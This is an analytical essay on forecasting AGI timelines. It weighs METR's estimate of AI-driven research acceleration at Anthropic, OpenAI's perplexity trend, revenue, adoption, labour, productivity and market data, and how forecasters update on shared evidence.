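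METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic ideas, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found none that seemed likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic meets this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic already has.

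### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Some of the most important findings did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

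Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions while accepting that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern if the speedup comes from a few techniques that others could copy. But it also means that companies are least likely to publish their best evidence of a feedback loop.

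Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private ones. Its public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, but readers of the public version could not have distinguished that from a speedup of 1.2.

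METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

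### OpenAI's record of prediction error

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) publishes OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this the best guide to how AI is advancing, because later training mostly draws out abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, a model that scores 0.91 typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of about 40%, and one that scores 0.76 gives it about 47%. Despite this seemingly small difference, OpenAI found that a model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another.

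Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, would take over three years at the old rate but less than six months at the new one.

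This is good evidence that pretraining has sped up, but only weak evidence that AI caused the speedup. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, though the company says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

The sevenfold figure also compares a period of fast progress with a slow one. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Models improved enormously over that period, but nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. OpenAI may also have changed how it splits text into fragments, which would affect comparisons with the oldest models. The researcher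 Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

Even with these weaknesses, log-perplexity could be very useful in 2029. It has no pass mark that all models could eventually reach, and OpenAI can calculate it for every base model as soon as training ends. If OpenAI also published the compute used to train each model, outsiders could work out how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

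### From a speedup to a date

The AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. It first isolated AI's contribution. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI alone would make progress 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues noted that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

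They then made several simple extrapolations:

- **Research taste.** They rated current AI against human researchers and extended the recent rate of improvement in a straight line. The forecast date is when the line reaches the level a Superhuman AI Researcher needs. The method leaves out any further speedup from automation.
- **Labor uplift.** They extended the self-reported productivity gains exponentially. This gave the latest date, though self-reports may be inflated, which would make even that date too early.
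- **Automation levels.** They extended Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI assists with, leads or does alone.
- **Uplift per ECI point.** Each extra point on the capabilities index seems to add more uplift than the last, so they extended that trend too.

Their other main method used simulations from their existing model, which vary unknowns such as how quickly ideas become harder to find. They kept only the simulations with a speedup of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the median simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because many of the simulations that matched the November figure had risen to it even faster.

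These methods all gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's data is misleading, it skews all the methods that rely on it in the same direction.

Filtering also still relies on a model in which a speedup this large had less than a 4% chance, even in the most aggressive version. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in that version and thought a speedup of 1.7 had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's confidence in the model should now fall to about 35%. A filtered forecast ignores this drop because it only selects the model's futures that fit the evidence. The simple extrapolations are cruder, but they depend less on the model's assumptions and seem somewhat more trustworthy here.

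### What else could explain the speedup

The period of faster growth is only a year long, and METR compared it with just 19 months of earlier growth. If Anthropic's true growth before October 2025 was 36% faster than its index shows, the speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR listed reasons why the company's early growth might have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. When Epoch AI tested public data for acceleration, it also had to allow for more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress.

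AECI also mostly measures tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's staff data show its agents failing at much shorter tasks than benchmarks would suggest, which is a reason to doubt that other abilities are improving as quickly. But METR's finding could hold even if AI doesn't work reliably on its own. A researcher who can check an agent's result in five minutes may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time.

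Compute for experiments may be the most important alternative explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. His argument uses a model by Greenblatt:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company would need 7.4 times as much labor to triple the pace through labor alone. If it increases both labor and research compute, three times as much of each is enough. Labor then accounts for 55% of the speedup, and AI accounts for less if some of the extra labor came from hiring. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

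METR was confident about training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments, so its confidence does not settle whether AI or extra research compute caused the speedup. One could still call AI the cause if Anthropic bought the extra research chips only because AI had made its researchers faster. But the reliance on extra chips would still matter for forecasting, because a feedback loop that needs ever more research compute will weaken when chips run short.

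METR also studied only Anthropic. OpenAI's record shows an acceleration too, but in a different quantity, and OpenAI attributes it mostly to different causes. A similar investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would help more than a second one at Anthropic, because it could show whether other companies gain as much from AI or whether Anthropic was mostly catching up.

METR thought it might instead be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and because AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model can do in practice. How to weigh these objections together is a matter of judgment, but none of them brings the estimate back to 1. A real speedup of 1.3 to 2 times, with AI responsible for roughly half of it or more, fits most of the evidence.

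### A loop that sustains itself and one that fades

A faster pace does not by itself mean that the loop will continue. If AI gives researchers one large boost but then gets no better at research, they soon use up the easier ideas and the pace falls back. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement in algorithms must add enough research labor to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper on this condition, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, for METR in July 2026.

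The table shows how much difference this makes in an invented example. Before the speedup, training compute, research compute, research labor and algorithmic efficiency all triple each year. Each doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard. AI then raises research labor ninefold, which doubles the overall pace. The rows differ in how much research labor AI adds with each later doubling of efficiency. In the last two columns, growth in compute falls to 56% a year and companies stop adding human researchers.

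| Effect of each doubling in efficiency on research labor | Pace after 1 year, inputs growing as before | After 3 years | Pace after 1 year, inputs slowing | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further gain | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Doubles | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Quadruples | 5 | Over 40 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

A pace of 1 is the old rate of progress. The extreme figures in the last row mostly show that some other limit would take over. The columns with slowing inputs are the most informative. After one year, the pace there is still about twice the old rate if the loop is strong, but below the old rate if it is weak. We could tell these two cases apart even with an estimate as imprecise as METR's.

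Current data don't show which row is closest. Between February and October 2026, self-reported uplift at Anthropic rose sixfold. If algorithms improved at twice their old rate in those eight months, they became 4.3 times as efficient, so research labor grew about 2.3 times for each doubling in efficiency. That is close to the middle row, even if the self-reports are accurate. But the threshold for a self-sustaining loop depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If each doubling in efficiency makes further progress only 1.4 times as hard, then doubling research labor each time is enough to sustain the loop, and Anthropic may have passed the threshold.

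By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, and it says it is making strong progress. Meeting that target would show that AI can do the research, but not that models are improving any faster, since the automated researchers would compete with human ones for the same chips.

If AI is speeding up its own development in a self-sustaining loop, progress should have accelerated for several years at more than one company by the end of 2029. Index scores and log-perplexity would be improving faster each year, even though compute was growing more slowly and companies were adding few researchers. Grades on ill-defined work should also be rising faster each year. If they aren't, the loop may be confined to tasks that computers can check.

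If the feedback loop is fading, reported uplift could keep rising while the pace of progress fell back toward its level before October 2025. Companies would run many more AI researchers for each improvement they found, and staff would spend more of their time waiting for experiments. If the pace began to drop only when compute growth slowed, that would suggest the middle row, where AI helps a great deal but still depends on a growing supply of chips.

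To see either pattern, forecasters will need the same measurements every year, including scores for unreleased models and the compute each company uses for experiments. METR's study provides a first measurement at one company, and repeating it in autumn 2027 would already show whether the pace had risen above 2 or begun to fall.

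## What would revenue, productivity and employment figures show?

Most evidence about AI speeding up its own development comes from a few companies, which choose what to publish. Economic data is easier to get, and it measures whether AI does work that people will pay for, which benchmarks don't. AI companies' revenue should change first, followed by the number of firms using AI and then productivity inside those firms. Employment and wages in the jobs AI can do should change next, then national productivity and total output. The later figures matter more to most people, but AI's effect is harder to detect in them.

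### Revenue

Todd argues that revenue is the hardest benchmark to game, because companies won't keep paying more for AI unless it does more for them. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It had been $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, the two companies together would bring in about $108 billion a year.

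In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year after overtaking OpenAI's, or slow to OpenAI's three- or fourfold. So far, its growth has been between those rates. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter and OpenAI's nearly 50%. Either rate, if sustained for a year, would multiply revenue almost fivefold.

80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of the leading companies at about $100 billion a year. It finds that revenue growth has sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 5.5-fold so far in 2026. The table projects revenue from the end of September 2026 at each of these rates.

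| Annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Revenue reaches $1 trillion | Revenue reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5× | 2026 so far | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 4.7× | 2025 | spring 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| 3× | 2024 | late 2028 | late 2030 |
| 1.7× | Anthropic's target for 2028 | early 2031 | mid-2035 |

The last row uses a target of $190–200 billion for 2028, from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Anthropic was already earning at a rate of $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, so its revenue would need to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to reach the target. Companies have reasons to give investors cautious targets, but this one is far below the trend.

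Todd thinks AI that earned $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, meaning AI that can do most remote work. He calls the figure an order-of-magnitude guess. White-collar workers earn roughly a quarter of world output, and $10 trillion is just under a tenth of it. For such a system, $1 trillion seems too little, and $100 trillion would be nearly everything the world produces. Companies adopt technology slowly, so a system that had just reached $10 trillion would probably earn several times more once they had fully deployed it.

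He also notes that automation makes work cheaper, so AI might replace $25 trillion of labor and earn $10 trillion or less. That gap could weaken the test considerably. In the spring, Todd estimated that AI could do a coding task for $0.30 that a person would do for $30. At that ratio, AI could replace all $25 trillion of white-collar labor and earn only $250 billion. Prices would fall that far only if competition were fierce and chips were plentiful.

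If revenue instead leveled off at $500 billion, about 2% of white-collar pay, forecasters would see the flattening well before 2030, because on the trends since 2024 revenue would reach that level between September 2027 and the spring of 2028. This plateau would suggest Todd's long scenario, in which AI runs out of well-defined tasks to take over, and it would leave less money for further growth. Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest data center companies need about $300 billion in annual AI revenue to break even on their infrastructure, so $500 billion would cover what they have built but not the trillions that the next stages would cost.

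Forecasters would have to check prices before drawing conclusions from revenue. If customers used ten times as much AI at a tenth of the price, revenue would be flat while AI did far more work. Price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Whether revenue levels off would be useful but not decisive evidence about timing. The worked example of a 2030 without AGI gave 7% to the fast scenario, 44% to the medium one and 49% to the long one. Suppose the chance that revenue has leveled off below $1 trillion by then is 5%, 30% and 70% in those scenarios. If it had leveled off, the probability of the long scenario would rise to 72%. If it kept growing, the long scenario would fall to 28% and the medium one would rise to 59%. The likelihood ratio between the medium and long scenarios is a little over two in either case, favoring the long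 scenario if revenue leveled off and the medium one if it kept growing.

Revenue figures have a short lag but contain some noise. Companies often quote a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI indicated a run rate of $70 billion for September and later told investors it was $20 billion lower, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). The two companies also count revenue differently. Errors in the level of revenue matter much less than errors in its growth rate. If today's total is wrong by 20%, the date when revenue would reach $10 trillion moves by about six weeks at 2025's pace of growth. Assuming threefold instead of 5.5-fold annual growth moves that date by a year and a half.

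### Use by firms

About 25% of American businesses use AI, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous estimate, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks, so it has almost no lag. Comparisons with the years before 2026 are unreliable because, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function.

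The share of businesses using AI, measured with the new question, was 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It has therefore risen by about seven points in a year. At that pace, a little over half of businesses would use AI at the end of 2030.

Estimates of AI use depend on whether a survey counts firms or individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that when researchers asked individuals instead, about 41% said they used generative AI for work. Many of them presumably work for firms that would say they don't use AI.

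Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% did, according to an article by TechInformed (2026) on research at the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In 2023, firms had expected much faster growth than they saw. A sudden jump in planned use would now be worth taking seriously as a forecast.

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when few firms took up AI, mostly because existing customers spent more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), meaning that existing customers now spend about nine times as much as a year ago. If that figure covers all its customers, existing customers account for roughly three quarters of its revenue. About 250 customers each spent at least $10 million in the past twelve months.

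Most occupations that use AI use it for a small share of their tasks. *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (Richter, 2026) quotes a Google study of how people use its AI services. Occupations with some AI use cover 88% of American employment, but the median one uses AI for only 21% of its tasks. Only 3% of occupations use it for more than three quarters of their tasks.

The companies that use AI most are probably a better guide to how near AGI is than the average firm. If AI could do most remote work, the effects would appear first in a few companies that had handed whole departments over to it, while most businesses had barely changed. If even the heaviest users stopped increasing their spending on AI, slow adoption would be a poor explanation for that.

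### Productivity inside firms

Google's figure allows a rough estimate of how much AI could be raising a typical worker's productivity. If all tasks take equal time and AI halves the time for 21% of them, the worker becomes 12% more productive. If AI did those tasks instantly, the gain would be only 27%.

Productivity gains from AI don't necessarily raise profits. When all the firms in an industry save money in the same way, competition pushes down prices and customers get most of the benefit. Flat profits at firms that use AI would therefore be weak evidence that it isn't making them more productive.

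Revenue per employee can mislead in the other direction. At Anthropic it rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, but mostly because customers wanted more of its product and it had more chips to serve them. Comparing output per hour at similar firms that adopted AI at different times would be more informative. Those comparisons usually take years, because firms need time to reorganize and researchers need time to get the data, so results published in 2030 may largely describe the AI of 2027 or 2028.

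### Jobs and wages

AI is most likely to affect young workers first, since employers can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that disagree about whether this has happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Wages in those occupations rose, as one might expect if firms were keeping fewer but more experienced people.

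Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it depended little on whether a worker's firm had adopted AI. This seriously weakens the simplest explanation, that AI is replacing young workers directly, because the losses should then be largest at the firms that use it. Something else, such as a general fall in demand for those occupations, may have caused part of the decline in both countries.

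More recent figures point to a small effect on employment. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month from American payroll growth by replacing workers and adds 9,000 by making others more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss is about 190,000 jobs a year, or 0.1% of the labor force. The unemployment gap between entry-level and experienced workers is 0.6 percentage points wider than before the pandemic. Building data centers has meanwhile created jobs, and Goldman puts related construction employment 319,000 jobs above the industry's broader trend since 2022.

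Larger effects might be visible in call centers, where chatbots can already do much of the work. Goldman found in September that hiring had weakened in call centers, software publishing and advertising, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026). But Goldman described the effect on hiring across the whole economy as limited so far, so national employment figures are unlikely to show much effect for a while.

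Layoff announcements are too erratic to be useful evidence. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some may blame AI because it is a more flattering explanation than weak sales. In an OECD survey described in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut jobs.

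A recession would make these figures harder to interpret. Goldman found that automation has displaced more workers during past downturns, IBTimes UK reports. A recession in 2029 could therefore produce a wave of AI-related layoffs even if AI had hardly improved.

The wages of experienced workers may be a better guide than the number of jobs. While AI does only part of a job, the people who do the rest become more valuable, so their pay should hold up or rise. Once AI can do the whole job, employers have little reason to pay a person much more than the AI costs. A sustained fall in pay for experienced programmers or accountants, in several countries and without a recession, would be fairly strong evidence that AI had become a substitute for them.

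### National productivity and output

American labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over the past year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Parkiet's Polish report *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Productivity growth slowed while AI revenue multiplied, so AI can't yet be the main influence on it.

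The first estimate of quarterly productivity growth comes out about five weeks after the quarter ends, but later revisions can be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was 4.9%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026), more than double the growth rate for that whole year.

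Suppose quarterly productivity growth typically differs from its underlying trend by 2.5 percentage points, and that these errors are independent. We would then need 25 years of data (100 quarters) to be about 95% confident that the trend had risen by half a point. A rise of one point would take about six years to confirm, and a rise of two points about a year and a half. The real waits are probably shorter, because an overestimate in one quarter tends to produce an underestimate in the next. Even so, productivity data in 2030 could show a very large effect of AI, but probably not a modest one.

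Labor's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation would cause such a fall, but so could other changes, such as companies gaining more power to set prices.

Total output is also a weak measure of AI's abilities because building AI adds to output whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects the boost from AI investment to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Rising AI share prices also made shareholders richer, which added about 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the past year. Economic growth could therefore weaken in 2027 even if AI is improving quickly.

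### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues, including researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent about eight hours on average forecasting the American economy, first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

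The table gives each group's median forecast for annual growth in output.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expected growth of 2.0% up to 2030 if progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate. If progress is rapid, they expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI to cause roughly half of the decline.

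These forecasts imply that growth figures would be weak evidence of whether rapid progress had occurred. In the economists' pooled forecasts for 2025–2029, growth centered on about 3.4% with rapid progress (standard deviation 2.0 points) and about 2.4% without it (standard deviation 1.4 points). If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, growth of 4.5% a year would be only 1.9 times as likely with rapid progress as without it. Growth that high would raise an economist's probability of rapid progress from 14% to 24%, while ordinary growth of 2.5% would lower it to 9%.

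Timing is part of the reason, because AI that reached the scenario's level by the end of 2030 would have little time to affect average growth up to 2029. But the economists expected growth of only 3.5% even in the late 2040s, about 15 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks. The reason they gave most often was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

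The researchers then measured the sources of the total variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Differences over how fast AI would improve accounted for 0.3%, and differences over what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16%. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had instead concluded in 2025 that people disagreed mainly about the AI rather than the economics.

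This result calls for caution because two economists could both imagine "rapid" progress but have quite different AI in mind, and the researchers would count that as a disagreement about economics. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates. I don't think either problem could fully explain a gap as large as that between 0.3% and 16%.

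### Interest rates and asset prices

Markets could reveal expectations about AI years before it affects output. The usual argument starts from a standard equation for the interest rate after inflation:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here g is the expected growth of people's consumption, ρ is their impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to them. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so it takes a higher interest rate to persuade them. If θ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, the interest rate should rise by eight percentage points. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that fear should raise rates too. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

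Critics reply that the people who expect AGI own too little of the world's wealth to move interest rates, and that an investor who correctly predicts human extinction can't profit from it. In that case, low rates would reflect the beliefs of most investors, who may not have thought about AGI.

Long-term interest rates have risen by roughly one percentage point since early 2026, according to Goldman. In the equation above, a 10% chance of growth ten percentage points faster would produce about that increase. Higher expected inflation, larger government deficits or heavy borrowing to build data centers would also produce it, even if nobody believed in AGI.

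Share prices have a similar weakness, because on their own they don't show whether investors doubt that AGI is coming or doubt that AI companies will profit from it. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and reports of Anthropic's target for its stock market debut ranged from about $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Suppose the two companies shared $10 trillion of revenue in 2030, kept 20% of it as profit and were worth 20 times their profits. They would be worth $40 trillion in 2030, or about $23 trillion today if investors want a return of 15% a year. Their combined value of about $2.5 trillion would imply at most an 11% chance of this outcome. But if competition cut the profit margin to 5%, the same value would be consistent with a chance of up to 44%.

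80,000 Hours notes that extrapolating the growth in AI companies' market value gives a similar date to extrapolating their revenue growth. This adds little support for that date, because investors who expected the trend in market value to continue would already have bought the shares, and the price would have jumped at once.

Chip rental prices may be a more direct signal. Todd argues that if AI could do a remote worker's job and chips were scarce, companies would bid up the price of running it toward the worker's wage, perhaps $50 an hour. In the spring, an Nvidia H100 chip rented for around $2 an hour, and Todd estimated that each could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing.

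A shortage of memory chips could also raise the rental price of AI chips, so a moderate increase would be only weak evidence that their work had become more valuable. A rise from $2 to $20 for an aging chip would be much harder to explain unless its work had become far more valuable. If rental prices returned to their old trend while AI revenue leveled off, Todd's long scenario would look considerably more likely.

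### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even very capable AI will change the economy over decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

The argument is that several steps separate an invention from its effects. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn what it is good for, and organizations have to reorganize around it. The first factories to buy electric motors often just put one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned buildings and workflows so that each machine had its own motor, and a better motor would not have made that redesign much faster.

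The steps are slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Before a hospital can hand over diagnoses to a model that did well on a test, it has to find out how the model fails with the hospital's own patients, and somebody has to accept responsibility. Automating one task also makes output depend more on the remaining ones. Even if AI can design a hundred drugs in a day, the clinical trials still take years and limit the drug company's output.

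Events in 2026 fit this view fairly well. AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and a quarter of American businesses used it, but productivity growth was lower than in 2024. A forecaster who had known about the mathematical results in advance would probably have predicted much larger economic effects.

The comparison with electricity has weaknesses. A factory owner had to install wiring, while a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. Todd expects AI to become easier to adopt as it improves, because a system that can do a whole job requires less reorganization than one that does a fifth of it. New companies can also organize around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Anthropic and OpenAI can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent AI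 from improving itself.

Most of this dispute is about AI's effects rather than its arrival. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and still expect AI to pass the AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI, which concerns what a system could do after three months of preparation. Their view of adoption matters more for Steve Newman's definition of AGI, which requires AI to be able to take over nearly all economic activity at a competitive cost.

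### Weak data with AGI, strong data without it

For the same reasons, poor economic figures in 2030 would not show that AGI was far away. Suppose AGI arrives in January 2030 and makes a firm 50% more productive once the firm has reorganized. If firms producing 2% of output reorganize in the first year, national productivity rises by 1%. Nobody could reliably distinguish that rise from the usual noise until years later.

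Official statistics would also miss some of what AI produces. When a household pays AI $0.30 for work that used to cost $30, recorded spending falls by $29.70 even though the household gets the same result. Measured output falls too, unless statisticians treat the two as the same product and adjust for the lower price. A proof of a famous theorem adds almost nothing to measured output. The hours staff spend redesigning their work count as labor now, but the benefit appears later, so measured productivity can fall while a firm is adopting AI successfully.

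Strong figures would be ambiguous too, because technology short of AGI could produce them. In Goldman's baseline forecast, AI eventually raises productivity by 15% and displaces about 9% of American workers over a decade. If the whole gain came within that decade, it would add about 1.4 points a year, nearly doubling the 1.5% growth rate of 2007–2019, while most people kept their jobs. In the late 1990s, information technology added about 0.65 points a year to a related measure of productivity growth.

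Growth of 10% a year in a rich country would be hard to explain without AI that could replace most workers. Some economists think AGI could eventually bring growth of around 30%. But even when AI experts in the survey assumed rapid progress, their median estimate was only a 10% chance that American growth would average more than 6.5% in the years up to 2030.

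## Would the same evidence bring opposing forecasters together?

Economists who imagined the same rapid progress in AI still disagreed about its effect on growth, so they would draw different conclusions from the same growth figures. AGI forecasters with different ideas about AI have the same problem with benchmarks, chip orders and revenue. They disagree about how probable each result would be if AGI were near, so the same result should change their forecasts by different amounts.

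### How one result can widen a gap

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they started with the same beliefs and what each now believes is common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. If people start with different beliefs, new evidence can push them further apart.

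Suppose Ana gives AGI by the end of 2035 a 60% chance and Ben gives it 20%. Both wait to see whether AI's 80% time horizon reaches a working year by the end of 2030. Ana puts the chance of this at 90% if AGI is coming by 2035 and 40% if it isn't. Ben thinks METR's tasks are too tidy for the result to be evidence about AGI, so he puts the chance at 80% either way.

| | Ana's chance of AGI by 2035 | Ben's chance | Gap |
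|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Horizon reaches a working year | 77% | 20% | 57 points |
| Horizon falls short | 20% | 20% | None |

A short horizon would end the disagreement between Ana and Ben. But Ana gives the long horizon a 70% chance and Ben gives it 80%, so they will probably disagree more in 2030 than they do now.

The gap between two people's forecasts can widen even when they agree about what the evidence means. If Ana had started at 20% and Ben at 1%, and both accepted a likelihood ratio of four in favor of AGI, they would move to 50% and 4%, widening the gap from 19 points to 46. Five independent results of the same strength would take Ana to over 99% and Ben to 91%, so enough shared evidence eventually produces agreement. But forecasters are unlikely to have five independent tests of AGI by 2030.

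A single test can be expected to bring two forecasters closer together only if they disagree about how likely each result is. A consistent forecaster expects the test to leave their own forecast unchanged on average, so if both forecasters give each result the same probability, the expected gap between them, in percentage points, can't be smaller than today's gap.

### Twenty-two forecasters look for a crux

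*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the minds of people who disagree. The participants disagreed about the risk from AI rather than when AGI would arrive. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

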